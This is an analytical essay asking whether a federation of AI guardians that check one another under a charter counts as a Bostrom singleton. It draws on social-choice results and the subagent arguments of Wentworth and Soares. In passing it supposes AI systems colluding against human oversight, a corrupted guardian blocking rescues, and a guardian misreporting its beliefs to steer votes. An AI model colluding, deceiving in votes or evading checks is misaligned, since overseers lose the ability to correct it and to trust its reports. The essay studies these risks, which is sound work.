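# Whether a federation of mutually checking AI systems still counts as a singleton

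## What a singleton is, and the two questions a federation raises

A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, borrowed the word from set theory, where it means a set with exactly one member. He wanted one term to cover a world dictatorship, a democratic world government and a superintelligent machine that nobody could thwart. Writers on artificial intelligence usually mean the machine, or the state or company that controls it. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), for instance, cites the definition when discussing a state that wins the race to superintelligence and then forcibly stops every other AI programme.

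Some people hope instead that several powerful AI systems will protect humanity together, with each able to check the others. Such a group is a federation if its members keep separate goals, builders or hardware, check one another, and act together under an agreement. The agreement, which may be a treaty, a legal code or a program, specifies when the members act jointly and what they do to a member that breaks the rules. A federation may still be a singleton, although it looks like the opposite of one. It may also be no safer than a singleton, if the agreement poses the danger that a single machine would have posed.

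### Bostrom's definition

According to Bostrom, the agency at the top of a singleton could, among other powers, prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and exert effective control over major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. Whether a government counts as a singleton also depends on where its domain ends. A government of the whole Earth would not be one if independent space colonies lay within reach. Two singletons could exist in the same universe if they were too far apart to affect each other.

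Bostrom's phrase "Among its powers would be" is loose, and some later definitions are stricter. LessWrong's wiki entry *Singleton* requires both abilities. The difference doesn't matter for a world dictator. It does matter for an alliance that can make decisions at the highest level but might not survive a quarrel between its members. The wiki's definition excludes such an alliance, while Bostrom's arguably doesn't.

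The term "single agency" is similarly loose. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) requires only that a singleton have some mechanism or decision procedure that solves its internal coordination problems, and even a stable alliance of leading powers can qualify. Pablo, who created the Effective Altruism Forum's entry on the subject, is stricter and requires humanity to behave roughly like a coherent agent. A council of states that votes on every issue has a decision procedure, but if it approves a plan in March and votes down the money for it in April, it is hard to call the council a coherent agent.

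Two related terms can also cause confusion. A world is unipolar if it has one dominant power and multipolar if it has several. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein count superintelligences, so they call a future multipolar if several superintelligences shape it, whether by cooperating or by fighting. The AI Alignment Forum's *Multipolar Scenarios* instead requires that no single AI or agent takes over the world. A federation of AI systems is multipolar if one counts machines, but it fails the Forum's test if the federation as a whole amounts to an agent and runs the world. The same arrangement can therefore be multipolar in its membership and a singleton in how it makes decisions, so showing that a world is multipolar is not enough to show that it has no singleton.

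### What a singleton is good for, and what it puts at risk

Bostrom considers the concept of a singleton useful because all singletons, however different, can solve global coordination problems. A coordination problem arises when each party does what is best for itself and all of them end up worse off than they would under a common plan. Arms races are the clearest example, and they are costly even when no war follows. He also lists a scramble to colonise space that would use up a common stock of resources (the economist Robin Hanson had modelled one), a single state or clique gaining a decisive technological lead, and evolution towards forms of life that nobody would have chosen.

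*The Future of Human Evolution* gives the fullest treatment of the danger from evolution. Suppose some agents spend part of their resources on things they find worthwhile in themselves, while others put everything into growing and copying themselves. The growers spread faster. A country could tax the growers and subsidise everyone else, but this would lower its total output. Countries without such a policy would then overtake it, so selection for growth would continue between countries. Only a power with no outside competitors can keep the tax in place. The argument requires that nobody can opt out of that power's rules, but not that the power be one mind. A federation would also have to prevent opting out if its task were, say, to stop anyone anywhere from building a certain weapon.

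The drawback, as Bostrom notes, is that if a singleton goes bad, a whole civilisation goes bad with it. When a state goes bad, other states limit the damage. A stagnant country may lose ground to its competitors, neighbours may intervene, and part of the population may leave. Foreign technology trickles in, and the sight of a better-run society may prompt reform or revolution. These correctives don't work on a bad singleton, because no society exists outside it. Its rule might also be permanent if surveillance and other security technologies let it suppress every internal challenge. Bostrom allows that a good singleton might deliberately keep a variety of societies inside itself as a hedge, which goes some way towards what advocates of a federation want.

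The same worry drives the case for having several AI systems. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, object to relying on one well-aligned system, whose goals match what people want. If the alignment is subtly wrong, or the world changes from the conditions the system was trained in, no backup, competitor or distributed check can catch the error. They also set out the opposing view, that many systems can race to the bottom, collude or deadlock, so spreading power multiplies the points of failure. They concede that decentralisation alone guarantees nothing, but reply that a lone system would still encounter other actors once deployed, without having been designed for them.

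Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein give a rough numerical argument for preferring many superintelligences to one. Suppose each new superintelligence has a ten per cent chance of sharing humanity's values. A single one would then probably not share them, whereas about a tenth of a very large number would, and those may be able to protect humanity. They judge the world with many to be safer, though only tentatively, since long wars between superintelligences could kill people as bystanders. The argument also requires the chances to be independent. If every builder uses the same flawed training method, there may be no superintelligences that share humanity's values. Even with independent chances, a federation of three is too small for averages to offer much reassurance.

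### How a system with many parts can fail at one point

A single point of failure is a part whose failure alone makes the whole system fail. In NASA's (2018) handbook of safety terms, the part can be hardware, software or a human being, and failure means the loss of objectives, hardware or crew. The usual remedy is redundancy, which means having a second part that can do the job if the first breaks down. Redundancy helps only if the same event does not disable both parts. *Safety Critical Systems Can't Have Single Points of Failure* (2014) gives the example of two aircraft engines that both stop when their shared fuel pump stops.

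A common-cause failure is one fault that disables or corrupts several supposedly independent parts together. The cause can lie outside the parts. *Common cause failures*, a chapter in a University of Idaho textbook, lists vibration, temperature, contaminants, miscalibration and improper maintenance, each of which can affect several identical components. Electropedia's entry *common cause failures* (2015), in an international vocabulary of technical terms, warns that this possibility makes redundancy less effective. According to *On the definition of common-cause failures*, a technical note in the journal *Nuclear Safety*, such failures have occurred in virtually all complex systems that use redundancy to achieve high reliability, and they contribute heavily to the risk of running nuclear power plants. Among AI systems, the shared cause might be a training method, a chip design or a badly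 drafted rule.

### Three guardians under a charter

In a small hypothetical federation, three AI systems, A, B and C, serve as guardians, meaning that their job is to protect humanity from catastrophe. Different organisations built them, and each guardian monitors the other two. A written charter binds all three. Any major protective action, such as shutting down a laboratory that is about to release an engineered virus, needs the consent of all three. If one guardian breaks the charter, the other two may disarm it. Only all three together can amend the charter.

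The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro described an earlier version of this idea in a 2007 talk at Stanford. A reader transcribed part of the talk in the comments under KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014). Omohundro thought that humans would probably be too slow to monitor advanced AI systems, and proposed that the systems monitor one another under a constitution, each with an interest in stopping any that broke it. He envisioned a large ecology of machines and people, and said that the thinking on it was only beginning. The effect of each rule is easier to see in a smaller case with three machines and a page of rules.

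The unanimity rule keeps one corrupted guardian from launching a major action in the federation's name. It also lets one corrupted or broken guardian block a rescue by withholding consent, and because withholding consent breaks no rule, the other two have no grounds to disarm it. Two honest guardians can use the power to disarm to stop a rogue, but two rogues can also use it against an honest guardian by accusing it falsely. The charter leaves open whether a disarmed guardian keeps its vote. If it does, the other two may be unable to act or to change the rule that blocks them.

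### Definition and risk

A, B and C raise two questions that we can answer independently. The first is whether together they meet the definition of a singleton. The second is whether they carry the same risk as a singleton, which is that one fault makes the whole system fail at once.

No single body governs American health care, but a large part of it had a single point of failure. Many hospitals, pharmacies and insurers, all separate organisations, depended on Change Healthcare, the country's largest processor of medical claims. In February 2024 a ransomware gang got into the company through a remote access server that lacked multi-factor authentication. The attack disrupted claims processing across the country, and hospitals reported losing more than $1 million in revenue a day, according to CMS's *Understanding and avoiding Single Points of Failure (SPOF)* (2025), a guide from the US agency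 that runs Medicare. Change Healthcare's customers were affected because they relied on it, even though it governed none of them. The failure was partial because providers improvised manual workarounds, but guardians facing an engineered plague might have no such fallback.

Conversely, a world republic with backup command posts, overlapping courts and many different societies inside it could be a singleton on anyone's definition and still survive the loss of any one part. It would have no outsider to correct it if the whole went wrong. If we know that a federation is a singleton, we know that it lacks such an outsider, but we still have to check whether the failure of a single part could bring it down.

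Four questions keep the two matters apart:

1. Is there one agency deciding at the top?
2. Can it defeat any challenge to itself?
3. Does it control its domain?
4. Which single fault would defeat the whole?

Questions 1 to 3 come from Bostrom's definition, and none has an obvious answer for a federation. The charter gives the guardians a decision procedure, which may or may not be enough to make them one agency. On challenges, *The Future of Human Evolution* sets a demanding standard. An alliance can be sure of its stability only if it has no outside competitors and runs its internal affairs so that no challenge to its constitution can arise from within. If A and B disarm C, it is unclear whether the federation has defeated a challenge or fallen to one. It is also unclear whether the guardians have enough control, because they deal with catastrophes and leave taxes and borders to governments.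 That restraint does not disqualify them by itself, since Bostrom allows for a singleton that only enforces a few background conditions, such as security, and goes almost unnoticed day to day.

Question 4 can't be answered without specifying what the system is for. One of the NASA handbook's definitions explicitly ties failure to the objectives of the particular project. The guardians have at least two objectives, to stop catastrophes and to avoid causing one, and a fault may prevent them from meeting the first without affecting the second. For example, a guardian that stops responding leaves the federation unable to rescue anyone, but doesn't attack anyone itself.

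A system can also fail even when a search finds no single fault in it. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, distinguishes a class of multi-agent risks in which the harm comes from interactions and nobody can trace it to one agent. Trivedi and colleagues give an example set in San Francisco in 2027. Three competing reservation systems learn to make phantom bookings to secure seats for their users. The restaurants' own systems respond by overbooking, and pricing algorithms react to the false demand. By the end of the evening, fully booked restaurants have empty tables and hundreds of people have had no dinner, though each system has done exactly what its builders asked.

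## Bostrom's world republic and universal moral code

Several of Bostrom's own examples of singletons look no more like a single agency than a group of AI guardians that watch, veto and disarm one another. He counts a democratic world republic, along with two arrangements that need no government: a collection of civilisations that have all arrived at the same values, and a moral code that everybody follows because doing so benefits them.

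### A republic and a consensus

Bostrom writes that a singleton "need not be monolithic". It can contain an enormous variety of independent agents pursuing their own goals, as a liberal democracy does, and its inhabitants or their elected representatives could decide what it does. In a democracy, one chamber of parliament can often block the other, and a court may strike down what both have passed, but the state still raises one army and signs treaties as one party. So the fact that one AI system can block another does not by itself show that they are separate agencies. That depends on whether the blocking happens within a procedure whose results bind everybody. A world republic would not be a singleton if a large country could safely ignore the laws its parliament passed.

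Separate hardware doesn't settle whether AI systems form a singleton either. Commenting on KatjaGrace's summary of a chapter of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, SteveG pointed out that even a singleton with complete technological dominance might have to run separate AI systems on distant devices because of the speed of light.

Bostrom also imagines that all sufficiently advanced individuals or cultures might come to accept fundamentally the same values or goals. The values, together with everyone who holds them, would then be an agency "in the broad sense intended here", even though nobody gives orders or enforces anything. His reasoning is presumably that people who want the same outcome will work towards it anyway, which is plausible only for some values. Cultures that all want the galaxy to contain as much happiness as possible can share out the work, but if each wants its own descendants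 to inherit the galaxy, they will fight over it, even though in a sense they have the same value. Cultures with a common goal could also disagree about facts, such as whether a certain experiment is dangerous, and obstruct each other in good faith. The example seems to need a condition about coordination, which Bostrom doesn't attach. It supports counting the guardians as a singleton only as far as their separate goals overlap, for instance in wanting humanity to survive.

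### How a moral code could come to rule the world

The moral code is closer to a federation, because agents can want different things and still have a reason to cooperate. Under the code, followers favour one another, for example by trading with each other first or coming to each other's defence. If enough agents accept the code, and they can tell well enough who complies and punish those who don't, outsiders have a selfish reason to join, and eventually everyone may adopt it.

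The number of followers and the quality of the monitoring depend on each other, as a toy calculation shows. Let preferential treatment from the whole world be worth 10 units to an agent, and let obeying the code cost 2. If a share p of the world follows the code, an honest follower receives 10p and pays 2. A cheat who only pretends to follow it pays nothing, and receives the same benefits except in the share q of dealings where others see through the pretence. Honesty beats cheating when

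10pq > 2, or pq > 0.2.

If monitoring catches cheats half the time, the code gains followers once more than 40 per cent of the world follows it, and loses them when the share is lower. If monitoring catches cheats four times out of five, the threshold falls to 25 per cent. If it catches them less than one time in five, the code can't spread, however many followers it already has.

The same arithmetic applies to the code's collapse. Once everyone follows it and monitoring works half the time, a few defectors only hurt themselves. A revolt would have to include more than 60 per cent of the world before cheating became worthwhile. That comes fairly close to the power to prevent internal threats. But if some new way of hiding cut detection from a half to a tenth, obedience would stop being worthwhile for everybody at once, although nobody's values had changed and no follower had malfunctioned.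 All the followers rely on the same monitoring, so they share a cause of failure. Bostrom mentions cryptography as an obstacle to singletons that rely on strong centralised control, but by this reasoning it could also undo a code with no centre.

Bostrom adds that a universally adopted code creates a singleton only if it is prescriptive enough to produce effectively coordinated, goal-oriented behaviour at the level of world society. If the code only required everyone to keep promises, its followers could still race each other to build weapons. A code that banned certain weapons, fixed each follower's contribution to inspections and specified the response to a violation would be more like a policy. Its followers would also have to apply it to cases that its drafters did not foresee. If each follower interprets the code alone, coordination may break down when it is most needed. If they set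 up a court to interpret it, the court starts to resemble the agency at the top.

### The wording of 2014

Bostrom returned to the concept in *Superintelligence* (2014). KatjaGrace summarises the book's definition of a singleton as a single global decision-making agency strong enough to solve all major global coordination problems. Bostrom's list of possible forms includes a democracy, a tyranny, a dominant AI and an alien overlord. It also includes the moral code, now described as a strong set of global norms with effective provisions for their own enforcement. He adds that a singleton may severely restrict its own role, for instance to making sure that everyone respects certain treaty rules.

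The 2014 wording accepts more kinds of agency than the 2005 wording. Bostrom dropped taxation and territory from the definition, along with the explicit condition that a code must produce goal-oriented behaviour, although the norms must still amount to "some form of agency". These changes make it easier for a federation under a treaty to qualify as a singleton. However, the agency must now be able to solve all major global coordination problems, whereas in 2005 Bostrom did not specify how many. This requirement may exclude a federation with a narrow job.

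Both versions support a broad reading of "agency", on which anything that reliably produces coordinated, goal-directed behaviour for the world as a whole is an agency, even if no person, office or machine makes the decisions. A narrow reading requires a single decider, such as a machine, a ruler or a government with a chain of command. The narrow reading is probably more common. The examples in LessWrong's entry are an AI that has gone through an intelligence explosion (a runaway growth in its abilities) and a world government with mind control and social surveillance.

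The guardians are not a singleton on the narrow reading, because each decides for itself whether to consent, although some theories of group agency would treat even a committee as a single decider. On the broad reading, they are a singleton if the charter reliably produces joint action and nobody outside the federation can overrule it. If governments could switch off all three guardians, for example, the federation would be a powerful agency but not the highest one.

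### A narrow mandate, a right to leave, and deadlock

Suppose the charter covers security but not taxation or territory. Bostrom allows a singleton to exercise such restraint, so what matters is what the guardians could do if they chose. Guardians that can close any laboratory on Earth against the local government's will could probably collect taxes from that government too. The charter does not authorize this, but the three guardians can amend it whenever they all agree. Because they can lift the limit themselves, they are still a singleton, though a restrained one.

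The case is different if the guardians' tools are narrow. Suppose they control only the locks on the world's DNA-synthesis machines. They could stop the engineered virus but not a nuclear arms race. Another commenter under KatjaGrace's summary, diegocaleiro, argued that a specialist of this general kind might still count as a singleton, since an agency that could only hold back harmful evolutionary pressures would serve the purpose for which Bostrom introduced the concept. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who had written a guest section on the same page, replied that a singleton with such limited capacity would not be very important, and that he was not even sure what it would mean. His doubt seems justified. To hold back evolutionary competition everywhere, an agency must be able to stop anyone from outgrowing it, and that ability would let it do much else. Guardians who control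 only the DNA locks are a clear example of a specialist, but they solve one coordination problem out of many and could not stop an army from seizing the locks.

Suppose that any guardian may leave on a year's notice. Whether the federation is a singleton then depends largely on what powers a departing guardian keeps. If C hands over its weapons and its access to laboratories, it resembles a minister who resigns, and the federation carries on. If C keeps its full powers, it becomes an independent force within reach of the others, like the space colonies that would stop a world government from being a singleton. In that case, the federation was arguably never a singleton, because it had promised not to prevent a threat to its own supremacy. One could reply that A and B might break the promise and disarm C as it leaves, but then the federation is a singleton only because its members would violate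 their own charter. In the same discussion, Sebastian_Hagen thought that other intelligent systems can do as they like under a singleton, so long as there is a predictable ceiling on how much power they can acquire. This suggests a middle position, in which a right to leave is harmless if no member that left could ever grow into a rival. Long before AI, federal states faced the further question of whether members can keep a share of supreme authority for themselves.

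Deadlock is harder to judge, because every government suffers from it. A moral code operates without anyone making collective decisions, and a federation can keep enforcing its existing rules while its members disagree about new ones. Deadlock is a bigger problem for the three guardians, because all three must consent to each major protective action. If each guardian independently agrees to a justified action 95 per cent of the time, all three agree about 86 per cent of the time. If each agrees 80 per cent of the time, all three agree only about 51 per cent of the time, and a federation that fails to act in almost half of emergencies hardly has effective control of its domain.

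Bostrom's definition sets no threshold for counting as a singleton. Even the coherence that Pablo requires is only rough, so it can be met to different degrees. Supremacy also comes in degrees. For example, a federation with a 1 per cent chance of falling apart each year has about a 37 per cent chance of lasting a century. It seems best to treat singleton status as a matter of degree and to specify where a given federation falls short. One treaty might stop every engineered virus but be useless against tanks, while another might cover every kind of weapon but go unenforced half the time. Calling both "partial singletons" would hide this difference, which matters to anyone living under them.

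### One entity or many

Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, and the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo raised the same difficulty in an online discussion of AI takeover. Tomasik had suggested that people might set several AI systems to monitor one another, much as dictators guard against coups by creating rival security agencies. He didn't expect this to keep humans in control for very long. Kokotajlo replied that AIs would probably cooperate too well for humans to play them off against each other. He also put the probability of a unipolar outcome between 50 and 90 per cent. By this he meant either that one AI or a clan of copies would be far enough ahead of the rest, or that the AIs that mattered would have values and worldviews similar enough to rule out serious failures to cooperate.

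Tomasik would not have called that last possibility unipolar. For him a world is multipolar if it contains agents with nontrivially different values, even if they never come into conflict. He made an exception for AIs that unify into one homogeneous compromise agent. He thought even tiny differences in training data or randomisation could produce different values, since humans are almost clones of one another and still disagree a lot. But he admitted that the number of agents depends on the level of analysis. The United States normally counts as one actor, although it consists of 330 million people with different values, and even a single person has conflicting emotions and intuitions. If many AIs with somewhat different values agreed on an overarching governance system, one could consider that system unipolar.

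Kokotajlo proposed basing the distinction between singleton and multipolar worlds on why people care about it. He argued that they worry about conflict and failures of cooperation, so a world should count as multipolar if either is a significant possibility. He accepted that a multipolar outcome was more likely than not under Tomasik's definition. Tomasik replied that his definition still left it unclear when a collection of agents is one entity. He observed that people are more inclined to see many entities where conflict is a significant possibility, which led back to Kokotajlo's test.

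The two men were defining "multipolar", not "singleton", and applying their tests to the guardians shows why this matters. A, B and C have separate goals, so they count as three if the test is difference of values. That cannot be the test for a singleton, because it would also exclude Bostrom's world republic, whose citizens have different goals by design. Under Kokotajlo's test, the better the charter keeps the peace, the closer the three guardians come to counting as one.

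The requirement that a singleton have no real possibility of internal conflict is awkward for advocates of a federation, who want members that can stop each other. Suppose system C behaves well partly because systems A and B could disarm it. The three have the means to fight but are unlikely to, because each knows what would follow. A country with a good police force is in much the same position, and it is still one country. A federation whose checks work is therefore one entity if the test is how probable conflict is. If the test is whether the members have the means to fight, the federation is many entities, and it could become one only by giving up the checks it was built to have. The probability test fits Bostrom's examples better, since he does not require the inhabitants of a singleton to be unable to harm one another.

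Counting programs would not settle whether a federation is a singleton. KatjaGrace notes that all the copies of one AI program might together be far more capable than the rest of humanity without forming a strategic unit, because different parties across society could control them. By the same reasoning, three different programs might form a single actor if they shared a charter.

### Whether so broad a concept is still useful

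Bostrom's term "singleton" covers a tyranny, a parliament and a self-enforcing code of conduct, so one could object that it is too broad to distinguish much. Knowing that the world will become a singleton does not tell us whether its people will be free, or whether anybody in particular will be in charge. Political theorists make finer distinctions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* contrasts a world state, which would have some coercive and centralised authority, with "global governance", which deliberately avoids both coercion and centralisation. Bostrom's concept does not follow this division, because it includes a moral code that followers enforce on one another, which would be coercive but not centralised.

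The breadth of Bostrom's definition also makes his prediction easier to fulfil. He thinks it more likely than not that life originating on Earth will eventually form a singleton. One of his reasons is the long trend from hunter-gatherer bands to chiefdoms, city-states, nation states and now regional alliances and international institutions. This trend is some evidence for a singleton in his broad sense, which treaties and shared norms could satisfy, but much weaker evidence for the single ruling machine that many people who write about AI associate with the word.

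Bostrom deliberately keeps the concept of a singleton broad so that it captures the ability to solve global coordination problems. He expects that intelligent species with this ability may in the long run develop very differently from species without it. For this purpose, it matters little whether a civilisation can call off an arms race through a parliament or through a moral code. He also warns against assuming that every singleton would have the vices of large human bureaucracies, such as rigidity and a tendency to expand their own powers.

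Bostrom's reason is a good one for sorting futures by what a civilisation can achieve, but it doesn't address how they go wrong, which varies greatly between singletons. A faction might capture the republic's government, but citizens could foresee this and vote against it, whereas nobody would object in a world that had converged on the wrong values.

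## A committee of three guardians: when a group is one agent

Even if a singleton needs a single decider, three guardians who each give or withhold consent might together count as one. In *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that a suitably organised group, such as a company, a court or a state, can be an agent in its own right, distinct from its members. Whether a group qualifies depends largely on how it turns its members' judgements into its own, so the voting rules in the guardians' charter matter a great deal.

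### What makes a group an agent

In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List (2021) sets three conditions for agency: an agent has beliefs about how things are, has goals, and can act on its surroundings to pursue those goals in line with its beliefs. An agent can run on biological hardware, as animals do, on electronic hardware, as robots do, or on social hardware, as organisations do. List suggests that group agents are a special case of artificial intelligence. On this view, a federation of guardians could be artificial on two levels, in its electronic members and in the social structure that joins them.

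List takes group agents literally because we can't explain what some groups do without them. Economists predict what a firm will do by treating it as an agent pursuing profit, and scholars of international relations modelled the Cold War as a game between two players. If the best explanation of a group's behaviour has to mention the group's own beliefs and goals, that is a provisional reason to think it has them. The argument doesn't cover pedestrians who happen to be on the same street. It also doesn't cover workers on strike or villagers who cooperate on a public good, because joint action alone doesn't create a new agent. But a group can be an agent even if its members disagree or fight each other for power, as long as outsiders still need to treat the group as an agent to make sense of what it does.

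Suppose a laboratory director wants to know whether the guardians will shut the laboratory down. If the only way to find out is to consider what A, B and C each want, the director is dealing with three agents and a procedure. If it works better to consider what the federation has found and is trying to achieve, there is a case for counting the federation as one agent. Some philosophers doubt that groups have minds at all. For example, Spiegel (2026), in *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals*, contrasts List and Pettit's account with one based on how individuals synchronise their intentions, and asks whether groups really exist. The director still needs to predict what the guardians will do, whether or not groups have minds.

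### Three consistent guardians, one inconsistent federation

A group can't act sensibly on contradictory beliefs, and its beliefs can contradict one another even when each member's are consistent. Suppose, for this case only, that the charter lets majorities decide. Under the charter, the federation intervenes against a research programme if and only if the programme is a threat and intervention is proportionate. The guardians vote as follows.

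| | Is it a threat? | Is intervention proportionate? | Intervene? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each guardian has applied the rule correctly. Yet the federation has decided that the programme is a threat, that intervention is proportionate and that it should not intervene, which breaks its own rule. Pettit named this problem the discursive dilemma. In *Judgment aggregation*, List (2012) traces it to work by the legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager on courts with several judges, though it doesn't depend on any legal rule. In one of his examples, a third of a government thinks that the country can afford a deficit, that if it can, it should spend more on education, and therefore that it should spend more. Another third agrees that the deficit is affordable but denies that the country should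 then spend more. The rest accept that an affordable deficit would justify the spending but think the deficit unaffordable. Majorities therefore accept both premises but reject the spending. Similarly, a council can approve a plan and later vote down the money for it even if all its members are sensible.

Majority voting is safe when a group faces one yes-or-no question or several unrelated ones. Problems can arise when the agenda contains three or more statements that can't all be true together but would be consistent if any one were dropped. Under the charter, "it is a threat", "intervention is proportionate" and "we should not intervene" form such a set. The guardians would meet many more, since a charter is mostly rules that connect findings to actions.

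A cleverer voting rule won't solve the problem completely. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that, for an agenda with two separate questions and a compound of them such as "both", no rule can meet all of these demands:

- It works for every possible combination of consistent and complete opinions among the members.
- It always gives the group a consistent answer to every question.
- It gives every member equal weight.
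- It settles each question only by the members' answers to that question, and by the same standard for all questions.

The guardians could give up the last demand by voting only on the two premises, threat and proportionality, and letting the charter's rule determine the action. This restores consistency, and the federation intervenes, although B and C both think it shouldn't. Suppose the charter also required that no milder measure would work, and each guardian denied a different one of the three conditions. Every condition would then pass by two votes to one, and the federation would shut the programme down even though all three guardians thought it shouldn't.

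Because of results like this, List and Pettit think a group's attitude on a question can't be reduced to its members' attitudes on that question. The group's view on intervention depends on all the members' opinions taken together, and their opinions about intervention alone don't determine it. This makes the federation look more like one agent, but it also means the federation can fail in a way that inspecting A, B and C would miss. If the guardians shut down a harmless programme that none of them wanted to shut down, the fault would lie in the procedure. List discusses responsibility for organisational failures using the example of the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that sank in 1987, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found sloppiness throughout the company, but the courts held nobody responsible to a degree that seemed to match the harm. He argues that in such cases the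 organisation itself should bear responsibility, and that sufficiently autonomous AI systems might too.

Voting on premises can also block action that a majority supports. Pettit's essay *Groups with Minds of Their Own* (2003) describes three judges who must order a retrial if the first trial used inadmissible evidence or the appellant was forced to confess. One judge finds only the first fault, one finds only the second, and the third finds neither. Two of the three want a retrial, but neither ground has a majority, so the judges would deny it if they voted on each ground separately. If the guardians' charter required them to act on any one of several grounds, the same voting method could stop them from acting even when two of them saw an emergency.

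The procedure also rewards lying. In the table, B believes that the programme is a threat but opposes intervention. If B votes "no" on the threat, that premise fails by two votes to one and the federation does not intervene. Its official belief is then the opposite of what most of its members believe, and anyone predicting its next decision has to work out what B wants. Premise voting therefore makes the guardians one agent only if they report their beliefs honestly.

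Alternatively, the guardians could vote only on the intervention, not on the reasons for it. They would then reject it by two votes to one without contradicting themselves. But the federation would have no view on whether the programme is a threat, and it could hardly explain why it spared this programme and closed the next.

### Unanimity and silence

The charter actually requires all three guardians to consent to a major protective action. In *Judgment aggregation without full rationality*, Dietrich and List (2006) study groups that may leave questions open but must accept whatever follows from what they already accept. Such a group must also treat each question separately and by the same standard, and adopt its members' views when they all hold exactly the same ones. For agendas like the guardians', only an oligarchy meets these conditions, meaning a fixed set of members whose unanimous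 agreement is both necessary and sufficient for the group to accept anything. If all members must count equally, the set has to include everybody, which gives the unanimity rule. The set shrinks to one member, a dictator, if the group must answer every question.

So the charter has a reason beyond caution to require unanimity, which is the only rule that meets Dietrich and List's conditions and treats A, B and C as equals. But on the votes in the table, a federation that requires unanimity reaches no judgment about the threat, proportionality or intervention.

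Since the guardians must either intervene or not, the charter in effect treats a lack of unanimity about an action as a refusal, but it should not treat a lack of unanimity about a fact as a denial of that fact. Suppose the guardians must act if a programme could cause a plague or a war. A expects only a plague, while B and C expect only a war. All three vote to act, as the charter requires, but they don't agree on which danger the programme poses. If the record said "no plague and no war", the federation would have acted for reasons it officially rejected. Recording "no finding" for each danger avoids that contradiction.

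### Keeping whichever option one has

Vetoes affect a group's goals as well as its beliefs. In *Why Subagents?* (2019), John Wentworth imagines a two-member committee that must agree unanimously to change its pizza. One member cares only about having pepperoni and the other only about having mushrooms. The first blocks a swap from pepperoni to mushroom, and the second blocks the reverse. The committee therefore leaves the two options unranked and stays with whichever it already has. This differs from indifference, because an indifferent agent would be willing to swap back and forth.

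The guardians could get into the same position over laboratories that handle dangerous viruses. Suppose they rank three possible regimes like this.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | Continuous monitoring | Spot checks | One central site |
| C | One central site | Continuous monitoring | Spot checks |

All three guardians would replace spot checks with monitoring. But A and B veto any move to a central site, and C vetoes any move away from one. So a country keeps a central site if it starts with one and never gets one otherwise. No single scale of value fits this pattern. If the committee's "no preference" meant "equally good", the central site would be exactly as good as both spot checks and monitoring. Those two would then be equally good, but every guardian prefers monitoring.

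Wentworth's main result suggests that the federation need not be several agents. For any system that chooses among finitely many options and whose preferences never run in a circle, some committee of members with vetoes, each with an ordinary scale of value, would make exactly the same choices. The size of the smallest such committee measures how many independent standards the choices reveal. For the three regimes, that committee has two members, because A and B vote alike. An observer who saw only the federation's choices couldn't distinguish three guardians from two, or from one machine with a gap in its preferences.

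### The argument for giving up vetoes in advance

Wentworth concluded in 2019 that such gaps need not be a flaw, because nobody can exploit a committee that just keeps what it has. Nate Soares disputed this, as he recounts in *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* (2023). In his example, Alice and Bob can each veto a trade. One offer takes a pepper from Alice and gives Bob two mushrooms. Another gives Alice three peppers and takes two mushrooms from Bob. If each vetoes the offer that hurts them, they get nothing. If they accept both, Alice gains two peppers and Bob ends up where he started. Alice can then give Bob a pepper, so that each has gained one. Soares expects that any agents clever enough to see this will find a way to do it.

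Wentworth changed his mind, and with David Lorell turned the objection into a general argument in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023). To see how it applies to the guardians, suppose 30 countries have spot checks and can only switch to a central site, while 90 have a central site and can only switch to monitoring. With every veto in force, nothing changes. But before any country applies, the guardians could sign a contract in which A and B give up their vetoes in the 30 countries with spot checks, and C gives up its veto in 30 of the other 90, chosen by lottery. Afterwards, 90 countries would still have central sites, but the other 30 would have monitoring and none would have spot checks, which all three guardians prefer.

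The lottery keeps the contract fair to C. Suppose each guardian scores 3 points for every country that gets that guardian's first choice, 2 for its second and 1 for its third. Without a contract, A and B have 150 points each and C has 300. If C gave up its veto in all 90 countries, its score would fall to 270. With the lottery, C's score rises from 300 to 330, and A and B rise to 180 each.

Wentworth and Lorell argue that a contract of this kind is available whenever a group prefers one option to another but can't rank a third option against either. The members can gain by making such contracts until no gaps of this kind remain, at which point the group's choices fit a single scale of value, perhaps with some ties. A committee of capable members would therefore tend to turn itself into something that chooses like one maximiser.

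Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge several assumptions. The members must expect the same opportunities to arise. If C expected far more countries to apply to leave a central site than A and B expected, the three might find no lottery they all liked, although bets or insurance between them could sometimes solve this. The members must also think ahead when they sign but vote on each later change as if it were the last, which makes sense if a designer sets their preferences in advance. Members who always think ahead would value a regime partly for what it might lead to, and would have to agree on a policy for changing circumstances. Finally, the negotiations must not break down over how to divide the gains. Soares concedes that this division depends not only on the members' scales of value but also on what each considers fair. AI systems that merge their goals face the same difficulty more directly.

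The contract must also bind, which matters particularly for guardians. When a country applies to leave its central site, C would do better to use the veto it signed away. A and B could threaten to disarm C for breaking its word, but they benefit from the switch and are poor judges of whether C has done so.

The strength of this pressure in practice is uncertain. Wentworth and Lorell note that most economists deny that real markets behave like a single maximiser. If these economists are right, somebody could earn money by arranging the missing contracts, so either large gains are available and nobody is taking them, or the model omits something that makes them hard to collect. In the dialogue, Soares accepts that many existing systems are worse at taking certain gains than at avoiding exploitation, but he doesn't expect this of AI systems capable enough to protect the world. The guardians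 would be that capable, so they would at least notice what they were losing through their vetoes.

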